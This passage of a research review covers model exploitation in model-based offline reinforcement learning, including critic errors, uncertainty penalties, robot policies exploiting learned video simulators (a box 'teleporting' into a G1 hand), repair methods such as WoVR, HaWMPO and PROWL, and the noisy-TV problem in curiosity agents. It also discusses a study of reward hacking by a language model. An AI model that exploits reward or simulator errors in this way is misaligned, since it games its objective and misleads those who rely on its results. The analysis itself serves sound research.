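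RAVL doesn't rely on uncertainty about the dynamics, so it still works when the model is perfect. With learned models it averages 77.3 across twelve D4RL datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE and 70.3 for MOPO. A method can therefore drop the model penalty on this benchmark and lose little performance if its value estimates are pessimistic enough.

Sims and colleagues suggest that the penalties helped because they accidentally dealt with edge-of-reach states. World models' predictions differ more from one another far from the recorded data, which is also where edge-of-reach states tend to be. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the variance of RAVL's critics was 0.49 for Hopper, 0.43 for Walker and 0.27 for the half-cheetah. These modest correlations are consistent with the explanation, but the penalties may also have helped in other ways, including the intended one.

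### Where model exploitation remains

The edge-of-reach problem arises only when rollouts are truncated and a learned critic estimates the return beyond the cutoff. Ha and Schmidhuber's VizDoom agent trained on whole imagined games without a critic, so it was exploiting the model when it learned to stop the monsters from firing.

MOReL is a less clear case. Sims and colleagues include it among the methods that fail, because its uncertainty measure also becomes zero under the true dynamics. But Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, point out that MOReL used rollouts of up to 500 steps, and that its halting state keeps the critic's estimates for unknown regions out of the targets. A test with short rollouts therefore provides little evidence about MOReL with long rollouts and a halting state.

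The experiment undermines the inference from a better score to a particular explanation. MOPO's penalty may have raised returns by keeping the policy away from the model's errors, by restraining an overoptimistic critic, or both, and we cannot tell which from the returns alone.

Sims and colleagues also regard model error as a problem, but a separate one that matters little on D4RL because the learned models there are very accurate over short rollouts. When they applied RAVL to tasks where the agent sees only images, they kept an uncertainty penalty alongside the multiple critics because the combination worked better than the critics alone.

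*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes a trade-off in rollout length, where short rollouts rely on many biased value estimates and long ones accumulate errors in the dynamics. In *ADM-v2*, Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used the longest rollouts, training policies on whole imagined episodes. Their own model, combined with an uncertainty penalty, gave leading results, while other models did worse because their errors accumulated.

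### Disagreement is not the same as error or danger

Where model error is the main problem, a penalty helps only if it is large where the error is large. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested this with the released code and trained model for Li and colleagues' offline walking robot. Over 100-step predictions, the rank correlation between the networks' disagreement and their true error was 0.90, so the penalty was mostly highest where the error was highest.

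The five networks' disagreement was far too small. If it were an accurate standard deviation, about 68% of the errors would be no larger than it, but only 4.6% were. One reason is that the program averages the networks' predictions after every step and gives all five that average as their next input, so their disagreement doesn't build up as the real error does. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, the share rose to 33%.

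A larger λ can compensate for a penalty that is too small by a constant factor, but not if that factor grows as the rollout gets longer. Singh studied one robot with one gait and trained no policies, so the effect on real returns is unknown.

*Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which a penalty of this type seemed to increase collisions. A simulated robot had to cross a ten-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, sensing its surroundings through 32 distance readings. A planner compared 50 action sequences at a time, penalising each for disagreement between world models. The robot collided in 26% of 200 runs with no penalty, 30% with a penalty weight of 1, and 34% with a weight of 5.

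Wang's explanation is that disagreement shows where the next state is hard to predict, while collisions happen close to obstacles. The correlation between the two was only about 0.11. A planner that avoids unpredictable places may therefore choose a predictable path beside a wall. Penalising paths that came too close to an obstacle, according to the predicted distance readings, cut collisions to 1%.

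The increase from 52 collisions to 68 is suggestive but could partly be due to chance. The test also used the penalty for a purpose it was not designed for. The planner's objective contained only the distance to the goal and the penalty, with no separate term for collisions. MOPO's penalty is meant to stop a policy from collecting imaginary reward, and its design assumes that the reward already covers what the designer cares about. Wang limits the conclusion to settings where the agent sees only part of its surroundings and where small differences in position can abruptly make the outcome worse, and expects such penalties to work better elsewhere.

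### Training across many possible worlds

Ni and colleagues dropped the uncertainty penalty. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 world models on the same data and treats them as a rough posterior, a sample of the worlds that are plausible given the data. It then looks for the policy with the highest average return across all of these worlds, whereas a pessimistic method optimizes for the worst of them or subtracts a penalty where they differ.

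NEUBAY's policy has a memory, which it can use to adapt to the world it is in. To train this, NEUBAY picks one model at the start of each imagined rollout and keeps it until the end. Kurutach and colleagues had found that doing so let policies exploit the model, but a policy can learn to recognise its world only if that world doesn't change at every step.

Ni and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a two-armed bandit, a game in which an agent chooses 100 times between two options, or arms, with unknown odds. Arm 0 gives 1 point half the time, and the dataset contains only choices of arm 0. The trained models make similar predictions for arm 0, but their predictions for arm 1 differ about ten times as much. With a large enough penalty, the agent always chooses arm 0, so it cannot discover that arm 1 is better even if arm 1 gives a point every time.

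An agent trained across the different models learns to try arm 1 for a while and then settle on the arm that seems better. Suppose it tries arm 1 ten times and stays with it if more than half of those tries are rewarded. If arm 1's true reward rate is 90%, the agent earns about 90 points, while the penalised agent earns 50. If that rate is 10%, the agent earns about 46 points, 4 fewer than the penalised agent.

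Trying an action does little harm in this game. But when a robot might fall down the stairs or a patient might receive the wrong drug, one bad choice could do far more harm than later good choices could offset. Ni and colleagues therefore suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

### Long rollouts with a limit

Without a penalty, NEUBAY needs another way to control the critic. It uses long rollouts. If a rollout lasts H steps, the value target for its first state is

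r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r̂_{H−1} + γᴴQ,

where Q is the critic's estimate at the last state. At γ = 0.99, the weight on that estimate is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. A long rollout thus replaces most of the critic's guess with predicted rewards. The targets for states near the end of the rollout still depend heavily on Q, but those errors shrink as they pass back towards the start.

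Because the model's errors can compound, NEUBAY uses layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each network and so limits how far a predicted state can move in one step. Without it, predictions for the half-cheetah diverged after about ten steps.

NEUBAY drops the uncertainty penalty but still ends an imagined rollout when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. Unlike MOReL, it doesn't penalize the policy for reaching this limit, and the critic estimates the return that would have followed. But the policy can't collect predicted rewards from beyond that point. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps.

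When Ni and colleagues made the limit stricter, ending rollouts at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data instead of the maximum, the average score on twelve D4RL datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. The critic's estimates were far above the returns the policies achieved, as the edge-of-reach explanation would predict. The researchers avoided limits looser than the maximum, so the experiments do not show whether policies would exploit the models if nothing stopped the rollouts.

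### Results on 33 datasets

NEUBAY had the best average score on 7 of 33 datasets, and 3 of these improvements were statistically significant. On each of the four benchmarks as a whole, some other method did better.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, walking and running | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL, walking and running | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL, robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
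| D4RL, ant in a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

(In the last two rows, the other method is the best that uses a world model.)

Results depended on the data more than these averages show. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies, and on 5 of 7 datasets with medium-quality behaviour and moderately broad coverage. On medium-quality data with narrow coverage, it was among the best on only 3 of 15. These narrow datasets give the models little information about what happens when the policy departs from the recorded behaviour.

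Ni and colleagues also added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY. On the twelve D4RL walking and running datasets, a small penalty made almost no difference to the average score, and the largest reduced it from 80.1 to 57.4. But on Hopper's medium data, the best penalty weight they tried raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Penalties also helped on two other datasets, each with a different weight, but consistently hurt performance on the maze tasks.

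The comparison somewhat favours the version without a penalty, because the researchers tuned that version's other settings first and then kept them fixed. They chose two of those settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, as much of the field does. NEUBAY removes the need to choose λ, but it still needs these trial runs, which a truly offline learner would not have.

### Cautious training of a language model

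Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution during offline training can make later exploitation worse, though they studied a language model rather than a policy trained in a world model. They trained the model on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers at three values of β, a coefficient that keeps the model closer to its original behaviour when it is higher. They then trained each version further on maths problems, using the average score from three learned reward models as the reward, and compared this score with the share of correct answers. Their measure of reward hacking rose with β, from 31 to 43 to 146.

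The study is too small to support a general conclusion. It covers one family of models and three values of β, and reports no repeated runs. Three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order by chance one time in six. Because β also set the strength of a second penalty during the later training, the comparison does not isolate the effect of offline caution.

The measure is questionable. It adds up only the moments when the reward, relative to its starting value, was ahead of accuracy, but for most of the training the reward was behind. With the lowest β the gap reached about minus three million, which suggests that a starting value near zero had distorted the scale.

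Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β makes the model's answers less varied and therefore easier to steer into the reward models' blind spots. But the answers' entropy, a measure of their variety, was almost the same for all three versions before the later training. The proof in the paper's appendix also implies that entropy rises with β, which contradicts their argument.

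## Robot policies trained in learned simulators: exploits and repairs

A conventional physics simulator needs explicit rules for how a towel folds or a soft handle bends, and its images rarely match those from a robot's camera. Some researchers therefore train a simulator on recordings of the robot. The resulting world model generates video by predicting the next camera frames from the latest ones and the robot's next few movements.

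The policy is often a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It usually learns first by imitating demonstrations, then trains with reinforcement learning to improve on the demonstrations. In a learned simulator, nobody has to put the objects back after every attempt, as someone would with a physical robot.

### Rewards for invented events

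A conventional simulator stores the position of every object, so a program can check whether the robot has lifted a box. A video model produces only images, so the reward usually comes from another network that estimates whether the generated frames show success. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network that gives a reward of 1 if it estimates the probability of success at 50% or more, and 0 otherwise.

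This network evaluates what the frame shows and has no information about what caused it. If the video model falsely shows a successful grasp, the policy gets the same reward as for a real one, and training makes the preceding movements more probable. Jiang and colleagues call such a mismatch between imagined and real outcomes a hallucination.

The walking robot was trained using RWM-O, with a penalty for disagreement between five small output networks. Training five video models with billions of parameters each would take a lot of compute. The projects described here instead correct the simulator or limit how much the policy depends on it.

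### A box that jumped into the robot's hand

The clearest example comes from Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*. They wanted a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it above a table. They trained a video model from scratch on 20 hours of "play data", unstructured recordings of the robot moving about and handling objects. During recording, people pressed a button to mark the frames that showed the task, and the reward network was trained on these labels.

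The policy controlled the right arm and the hips, sending ten commands a second. Differentiating through the large video model would have taken too much computing time, so that model only generated the frames, and a much smaller model supplied the derivatives for improving the policy. Each imagined rollout started from 32 recorded frames and continued for 16 steps, or 1.6 seconds.

Even in such short rollouts, the policy exploited the model's errors. In one, it moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it. One plausible reason is that, in the recordings, a hand in that pose was usually holding the box, so the model learned to predict a held box from the pose alone.

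Amigo and colleagues then ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, recorded what actually happened after the movements that the model had got wrong, and fine-tuned the model on this data. Seven rounds of this took 4.4 hours of real-robot data. A person wearing a headset and motion sensors also explored the video model, looking for badly modelled situations in which to collect more data. When the researchers replayed the two exploits in the corrected model, the box no longer jumped or slid.

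| Method | Successful lifts on the real G1 |
|---|---|
| Policy trained in the corrected video model | 8 of 10 |
| Imitation of demonstrations | 7 of 10 |
| PPO, a standard algorithm that does not use the model's derivatives | 1 of 10 |
| Policy trained with the small model as the simulator | 0 of 10 |

Amigo and colleagues give no success rate for policies trained before the patching, so we can't tell how much the patching contributed to the 8 out of 10 result. The policy beat imitation by only one lift. The last row is more informative because it suggests a poor simulator can ruin the policy completely.

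This way of collecting data mainly exposes errors that raise the predicted return. An error that makes a good grip look bad would stay in the simulator, as with the rug.

### Starting near the difficult moment

WoVR is a method for improving a vision-language-action model that has already learned from demonstrations. Its simulator is a video generator with about five billion parameters, adapted to respond to the robot's movements. Jiang and colleagues tested it mainly on LIBERO, a benchmark of tabletop tasks in a conventional simulator, which stood in for the real environment.

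The model generates video in short chunks, each based partly on earlier frames it generated, so errors accumulate. If the robot reaches a drawer handle during the tenth chunk, a rollout from the beginning has accumulated nine chunks of error before the moment that decides the task. WoVR therefore starts some rollouts just before that moment. The model receives the first frame of a recording and the last four real frames before the critical point, then generates the contact in its first chunk. The researchers set this starting point once for each task, based on where the original policy tends to fail.

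These are branched rollouts, as in MBPO, with starting states chosen for their importance. The first frame also stays in the model's input throughout, which keeps the scene from drifting. Without that frame, a standard measure of visual error rose from 0.091 to 0.133 over 512 frames.

The other part of the method keeps the model up to date. Jiang and colleagues trained the model on 1,500 recordings of the original policy and improved the policy inside it. They then recorded 1,000 attempts by the improved policy, refined the model on them, and continued training. Before the update, the policy's success rate inside the model could keep rising while its rate in LIBERO lagged behind, but the two rates were closer afterwards.

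They tested the parts separately on two groups of ten tasks, starting from a policy that had seen one demonstration per task.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 50.0% |
| Model trained on 1,500 recordings of the original policy | 75.8% |
| Model trained on 2,500 recordings of the original policy | 77.5% |
| Updated model, with every rollout starting at the beginning | 79.7% |
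| Full method | 82.5% |

Most of the gain came before the update. With the total fixed at 2,500 recordings, taking 1,000 of them from the improved policy added 5.0 points, and starting near the critical moment added 2.8 points.

Across all four groups of tasks, the full method raised the average success rate from 40.5% to 69.5%. The same learning algorithm reached 44.6% when it used 2,500 attempts in LIBERO without a video model. WMPO, an earlier method that trains in a fixed video model, reached 50.9%.

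WoVR has the most extensive real-robot tests of the methods in this section. On a Franka arm, across three tasks with 30 trials each, it raised the success rate from 51.1% to 80.0%, while WMPO reached 64.5%. On the less precise Piper arm, the rate rose only from 15.5% to 28.9%. With a stronger starting policy on the same arm, it rose from 34.4% to 56.7%. All of these were tabletop tasks, and Jiang and colleagues offer no bound on how far a policy trained this way may fall short of the best one.

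### Scoring imagined video for hallucination

Another option is to leave the simulator unchanged and reduce the reward when its video looks unreliable. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to estimate how unreliable the video is. They fed recorded movements into the video model and compared the generated frames with the recorded ones in chunks of eight. They gave each chunk a hallucination score between 0 and 1, based on how similar the image features, depth and motion were and on a rating of image quality.

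The network learned to predict this score from the generated frames, the movements, the current frame and the first frame of the rollout. It can therefore score imagined video for which no real counterpart exists. During policy training, the reward R for a chunk with score H becomes

R̂ = (1 − αH)R,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.3, an apparent success with a score of 0.8 earns 0.76 instead of 1.

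To check the detector, people examined 50 generated video chunks and marked 18 as hallucinated. When a hallucinated chunk was paired with a sound one, the detector scored the hallucinated chunk higher about 94% of the time. Image quality alone identified the hallucinated chunk in only 31% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance, so the hallucinated video tended to look better in this small sample. Image quality still makes up a quarter of the score that the detector learned to predict.

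The formula has a weakness that a more accurate detector would not fix. The training algorithm normalises each rollout's reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one rollout out of eight appears to succeed because of a hallucination, and the other seven get zero reward. Its normalised score is about 2.5 whether its reward is the full 1 or a penalised 0.76, because the division cancels the penalty. The penalty can steer the policy away from the hallucination only if the group also contains a more reliable success.

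With α fixed at 0.3, HaWMPO averaged 63.7% on three groups of LIBERO tasks, compared with 48.7% for the original policy and 60.9% for WoVR without its model update. Compared with that version of WoVR, the hallucination score added 8.0 points on one group and 2.6 on another, but lowered the result by 2.4 on the third. Raising α to 1 turned that loss into a gain of 2.2 points. The paper describes α both as fixed and as tuned for each group. The best α depends on the task, as does the best weight λ for an uncertainty penalty.

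A real G1 robot had to put a tissue in a box and headphones on a stand, with 20 trials of each task. The original policy succeeded in 27 of the 40 trials, WoVR in 29 and HaWMPO in 32. Chen and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, and the five-trial difference between HaWMPO and the original policy could easily be due to chance.

### Correcting the dynamics with preferences

RENEW, the method that Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested in mazes, changes the model's predictions by asking which of two imagined events is more realistic. For single transitions, the calculation is simple. If the model gives outcome A the probability M(A) and outcome B the probability M(B), then the predicted chance that someone prefers A is

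M(A) / (M(A) + M(B)).

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the robot passing through the table and 0.2 to it stopping at the edge. It then predicts a 25% chance that a person will call stopping more realistic. If the person does, the loss is −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39, and training raises the probability of stopping relative to passing through. The loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so 0.06 and 0.02 would give the same loss. The person also can't indicate that both outcomes are wrong by choosing between them.

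RENEW uses an ensemble of three models to choose its questions. It picks starting states more often where the models disagree, and remeasures the disagreement after each round of training. In the maze test, each question offered four possible next states, so choosing the most plausible one produced three comparisons.

In 10 × 10 mazes, comparisons from randomly chosen states raised accuracy to only 93.2%, against 97.2% for RENEW's targeted comparisons. The benefit of targeting was smaller in 20 × 20 mazes (94.9% against 93.2%), where the margins of error overlapped. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, random comparisons increased the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while targeted ones reduced it to 0.026. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suspect that random comparisons overwrote correct predictions, because fine-tuning used none of the original data.

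The targeting, like an uncertainty penalty, can miss errors that all the models share. A person exploring the model with a headset, as in the G1 project, might notice these errors.

### An adversary that stays close to realistic behaviour

*PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate policy, an adversary, to find the simulator's errors. The adversary plays the actual Minecraft game, and the simulator, a video model, predicts the same stretch of play from the same actions. The adversary's reward measures the prediction's error, much as in curiosity-driven learning. This reward combines errors in a compressed version of the frames with errors in how the image moves.

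Rewarding error alone would encourage bizarre behaviour. The adversary therefore maximises

average error score − c × average divergence from a reference policy.

The reference is a frozen policy pretrained on human play, and the adversary starts as a copy of it. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, and c determines how closely the adversary must follow the reference.

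The video model trains on an even mixture of human recordings and trajectories that the adversary found. A buffer ranks the adversary's trajectories by the model's current error, so those it has since learned to predict get lower priority.

With c = 0.5, the adversary resorted to spinning the camera roughly twice as fast as in the other runs. The model could in principle learn to predict such footage, but doing so used up capacity and introduced visual artefacts. This behaviour did not dominate at the stronger settings of 1.0 and 1.5.

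Some unusual camera movements are useful, however. *Introducing PROWL* (Hawke, 2026), a post from the company Odyssey, describes an adversary that learned to turn 180 degrees and dash away, a move absent from the human recordings. The original model's video collapsed halfway through the turn, but the retrained model rendered it correctly. Useful movements thus differ from pointless ones partly in degree, and the researchers have to find a suitable value of c by trial.

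As a control, Güzel and colleagues repeated the procedure with the frozen reference policy collecting the data and the same amount of compute. They report that PROWL predicted more accurately than both this control and the original model. The tests covered three building tasks absent from training, failures that other adversaries had found, unfamiliar combinations of actions, and predictions of up to 10.8 seconds. They used a version with c = 1.0 for the new tasks and combinations and one with c = 1.5 for the other adversaries' failures, so no single setting had to do well on every test. All the measures compare predicted video with the game, and none shows whether a policy trained inside the improved model would play better.

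### Training the simulator against its worst case

Dann, Mansour and Mohri put the idea of an adversary into mathematical form in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. Some value inversions are unavoidable in an imperfect model, but training can try to limit the size of the gap between predicted and real returns. They propose choosing the model M that minimises

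the largest value, over all policies π, of |J(π, M) − J(π, env)|.

This minimax objective minimizes the model's largest error in predicting any policy's return, rather than its average one-step error. Because it counts errors in either direction, it also covers good actions whose value the model underestimates.

Searching through all policies for the largest gap is impractical, so the adversary gets a simpler reward. At each step, the reward is W, the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and real distributions of next states, which is the average distance probability has to move to turn one into the other. If the robot always ends up at 2.3 metres and the model always predicts 2.5, W is 0.2 metres. Unlike total variation distance, W grows with how far off the prediction is.

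Let L be the most that the predicted return can change per metre. Then, for every policy,

|J(π, M) − J(π, env)| ≤ γL × average of W₀ + γW₁ + γ²W₂ + … over real rollouts.

The highest score any adversary can achieve therefore limits the gap for all policies. With γ = 0.99, an error of at most one millimetre per step adds up to at most 0.1 metres. If L is 0.5 per metre, no predicted return is off by more than about 0.05. But L can be very large where objects touch, as the gripper and the mug do.

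The paper calls this result a duality, but the theorem shows only that a large gap requires large errors. Large errors need not produce a gap. For example, an adversary rewarded with W could seek out errors in the predicted colour of the curtains, which would not affect the original objective.

The training procedure alternates between estimating where the model is wrong, collecting data there and refitting the model. It comes with this guarantee for the average of the models produced along the way:

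largest gap ≤ γLκ × (average estimated error on the collected data + error of the estimator).

The factor κ measures how thinly the data covers the places that policies might visit. Under the paper's definitions, it cannot be less than the effective horizon, which is 100 when γ = 0.99. With κ = 100, a perfect estimator and an average error of one millimetre, the bound is again about 0.05. If some policy visits a room 50 times as often as it appears in the data, κ is at least 5,000 and the bound is at least 2.5, which is too large to be useful for a robot whose return never exceeds 1.

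Another theorem shows that the alternation settles towards an equilibrium if both sides learn at least as well on average as their best fixed choice in hindsight. The objective includes a term that keeps the data distribution near a reference, much like PROWL's anchor. The proof requires this objective to be convex in the model's predictions, but it is generally not convex in a neural network's weights, so the theorem does not directly cover the networks in the experiments.

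Dann, Mansour and Mohri tested the accuracy of the resulting models on five simulated bodies. The initial data contained few examples from sensitive regions, such as contact with the ground or joints at their limits.

| Body | Error in sensitive regions, ordinary training | Same, minimax training | Reduction | Change in error over all regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.178 | 0.081 | 2.20-fold | 0.055 to 0.076 |
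| Reacher | 0.154 | 0.100 | 1.55-fold | 0.108 to 0.080 |
| Hopper | 0.140 | 0.075 | 1.86-fold | 0.100 to 0.068 |
| Swimmer | 0.383 | 0.205 | 1.86-fold | 0.282 to 0.184 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.235 | 0.135 | 1.74-fold | 0.232 to 0.134 |

The pendulum's overall error rose, which the paper attributes to the model trading accuracy in harmless regions for accuracy in sensitive ones. A larger problem is that the ordinary model was trained only on the initial, biased data, while the minimax procedure could collect new transitions from any state. The 1.5- to 2.2-fold reduction therefore reflects both the new objective and the extra, better-targeted data.

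Another experiment gave both methods a million steps in the environment and then trained a fresh policy inside each finished simulator. Policies from the minimax simulators came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, while those from the ordinary simulators failed on three. This is better evidence because it measures the return of a policy that could exploit the model throughout its training. The ordinary method had collected its data with a policy that pursued reward, so the result mainly supports seeking out the model's errors while collecting data. The test environment, which the paper calls "real", was MuJoCo, a conventional physics simulator.

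### What each repair requires

| Repair | New experience | Human judgement | Trusted simulator | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running exploits on the G1 | 4.4 hours on the robot | Marking task frames, exploring with a headset | Not needed | Real robot |
| WoVR | Attempts by the improved policy | Success labels for the reward network | Not needed | LIBERO and two real arms |
| HaWMPO | None during policy training | None for the hallucination score | Not needed | LIBERO and a real G1 |
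| RENEW | None | 1,600 comparisons in the maze test | Replaced the human judges in the tests | Mazes, puzzles and simple control tasks |
| PROWL | Continual play by the adversary | Human recordings at the start | The game itself | Minecraft |
| Minimax training | A million steps in the policy test | None | Supplied all the transitions | Simulated bodies |

The evidence for RENEW, PROWL and minimax training comes only from simulation. The two adversarial methods would be difficult to use on a physical robot because each needs easy access to the correct outcome. A program can place a simulated body in any state, but a real robot has to move into that state. An adversary that seeks out badly predicted contacts may also damage the robot or whatever it touches. The G1's exploiting policies moved a hand near a light task object, but an error-seeking policy for a heavier machine would need separate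 safety limits.

RENEW has not been tested with people in place of the program. People can easily see that a box has jumped across a table, but it is harder to judge whether a gripper would slip after touching a handle, and a wrong answer would train the error into the model.

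## Curiosity agents and the noisy-TV problem

A curious policy seeks out prediction errors by design. In Schmidhuber's 1990 system, when there is no task reward, the policy C (the "controller") and the world model M push one quantity in opposite directions:

minimum over M, maximum over C, of the average of ‖M(s, a) − s′‖² over the transitions that C brings about.

This is a minimax objective. In the 1990 version, M had an extra output that predicted the size of its own error. Because M was a neural network, the program could calculate how a small change in C's actions would alter that predicted error, and adjust C to raise it. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) notes that any sensible reinforcement-learning algorithm would also work, as long as C is rewarded when M's predictions differ from reality.

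### Why the conflict can help the agent

As M learns to predict a newly found corridor, C's reward there shrinks. C gets "bored" with the corridor, in Schmidhuber's description, and moves on to parts of the environment that M can't yet predict. Random actions would mostly produce data about places M can already predict.

C also earns its reward only from real transitions, so unlike a policy training inside a world model, it can't exploit an error without supplying data about it. If the environment is deterministic and M can learn all of it, M eventually makes no errors anywhere C can go, and C can earn no more reward.

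### A comparison with generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks used to produce realistic images. The generator makes images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Schmidhuber argues that a GAN is a special case of the 1990 system.

1. Each trial consists of a single action.
2. C receives no input from the environment. It uses internal randomness to produce an image, which is its action.
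3. In a fixed share of trials, a real image from a training set replaces C's image.
4. The environment returns 1 if the image belongs to the training set and 0 if it does not.
5. M receives the image and predicts that number.

M is then the discriminator and C the generator. C increases M's errors by making images that M mistakes for real ones.

This is the inventor's own interpretation of how the 1990 system relates to later work. The objectives match closely, but the systems have different purposes. People who train a GAN usually want the generator and discard the discriminator, while a curious agent explores partly to improve its predictor.

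GANs and curious agents also differ in what a lasting error means. GAN training ideally ends when the images are so realistic that the discriminator can only guess, so an error that the discriminator cannot remove is a sign of success. A curious agent, however, can get stuck seeking out errors that its predictor cannot remove. Schmidhuber notes that randomness in the environment is not a problem for GANs, because the environment's response to any given image is always the same.

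### Errors that never shrink

The 1991 paper already identified the flaw in rewarding raw error. As in the earlier example of the draughty window, random events keep earning C reward after M has nothing more to learn. How this affects C's choices depends on what else is in the building.

Suppose M's squared error in a corridor starts at 1 and halves with each visit. Nearby, a screen shows 0 or 1 with equal probability each time the robot looks. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25.

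| Visit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in the corridor | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Reward at the screen | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

From the fourth visit on, the screen always gives more reward than the corridor. The corridor's remaining rewards, however many visits the agent makes, add up to no more than the reward from one look at the screen.

The first two visits to an unexplored corridor would earn the robot 1.5, a gain of 1 over the 0.5 from two looks at the screen. But on each step across familiar floor, where M makes no errors, the robot misses the 0.25 it would have earned at the screen. Ignoring discounting, a round trip with more than four such steps lowers the return, so the robot may stay at the screen while most of the building is still unexplored.

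Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the example of an agent watching static on a television. Static is much more rewarding than one random digit. If each pixel on a 42 × 42 screen turns black or white at random, the squared errors add up to 1,764 × 0.25 = 441 per frame.

A better predictor would not solve the problem. When M predicts the true average outcome, its remaining squared error equals the variance of that outcome, so C's best response is to stay wherever the variance is highest. In a random environment, watching the television is therefore optimal under the minimax objective, even for a well-trained C.

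*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves a result of this kind for an agent with ideal forecasts. In its example, a machine has an alarm that is equally likely to ring once, after an unknown delay, or never to ring. At the start, the agent must choose permanently whether to inspect the machine. Inspecting it reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display switched off. If the agent skips the inspection, the display stays on and, at every other step, shows a digit chosen by the agent in one of two colours, picked at random. The agent knows the odds of the colours from the start, so it learns nothing from them.

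The reward for each observation is its surprise, −log₂ of the probability the agent had assigned to it. Both choices earn two bits at the first step. After that, the dark display earns nothing and each random colour earns one bit. At γ = 0.99, the discounted reward from the colours alone is about 50 bits. Every policy that maximises this reward therefore skips the inspection, for any discount factor between 0 and 1.

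Two rewards that don't measure prediction error also favour the display in this environment: a bonus for rarely seen observations, if the run is long enough, and empowerment, which rewards influence over future observations. Viteri and colleagues designed the environment to expose such failures. Their theorems describe the best policies under each reward, but a training algorithm may not find those policies.

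### Four sources of prediction error

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four reasons a prediction error can be high. The examples here apply them to the robot.

| Source of error | Example | Does more data remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | A corridor that the robot has entered once | Yes |
| Randomness | The screen showing 0 or 1 | No |
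| Missing information, or a model that is too limited | A lift that follows a timetable the robot cannot observe | No |
| Failed optimisation | A lift that the network could learn to predict, although training settles on a poor solution | Not reliably |

Curiosity should reward only the first kind of error, because it indicates that the robot has found something new and learnable. Burda and colleagues call the second and third undesirable. *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, an OpenAI post from the same team, says that both cause the noisy-TV problem. Failed optimisation can have the same effect while it lasts, although a better training method might fix it.

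The agent observes only the total error. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, express the difficulty with a standard formula:

average squared error = noise + bias² + variance.

Noise is the randomness of the outcome. Bias is the difference between the model's average prediction, over many possible training sets, and the true average outcome. Variance is how much the model's prediction would change from one training set to another. One argument is that a curious agent should seek situations where variance is high, since more data can reduce it.

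If M predicts the next digit on the screen by averaging the n digits it has seen, its expected error is 0.25 + 0.25/n. The first term is noise and the second is variance. After 10 digits the reward is 0.275, but only 0.025 of that comes from what M can still learn. Most remedies try to reward only that part, for instance by using the predictor's improvement instead of its error.

Randomness can also enter a game that is otherwise almost deterministic. OpenAI tested curious agents on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a series of rooms. Under a common testing practice called "sticky actions", the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. OpenAI points out that this makes the change from one room to the next unpredictable. An agent can then keep getting prediction errors by walking through a familiar doorway.

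### Features that keep only what the agent can affect

Pathak and colleagues, whose reward formula appeared in the background section, tried to remove irrelevant noise before measuring the prediction error. In their example, an agent watches leaves move in a breeze. The movement is hard to predict pixel by pixel, but it doesn't affect the agent.

Pathak and colleagues divide the things that can change an image into those the agent controls, those it does not control but that can affect it (such as another driver's car), and those it neither controls nor is affected by. They want the predictor to cover the first two groups and ignore the third. Their method trains three networks.

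1. An encoder φ turns each image s into a list of numbers, its features φ(s).
2. An inverse model receives φ(s) and φ(s′), the features before and after an action, and predicts which action the agent took. Its errors also train the encoder.
3. A forward model receives φ(s) and the action and predicts φ(s′). Its squared error is the intrinsic reward.

The moving leaves don't help the inverse model predict whether the agent turned left or right, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent them, and they should produce no error in the forward model. Features learned this way are called inverse-dynamics features.

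For the same reason, the features may also miss things in the second group. Seeing another driver's car may not help identify the action the agent just took, even if the car is about to hit the agent. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues list as a possible drawback that the features may leave out important things the agent can't immediately affect.

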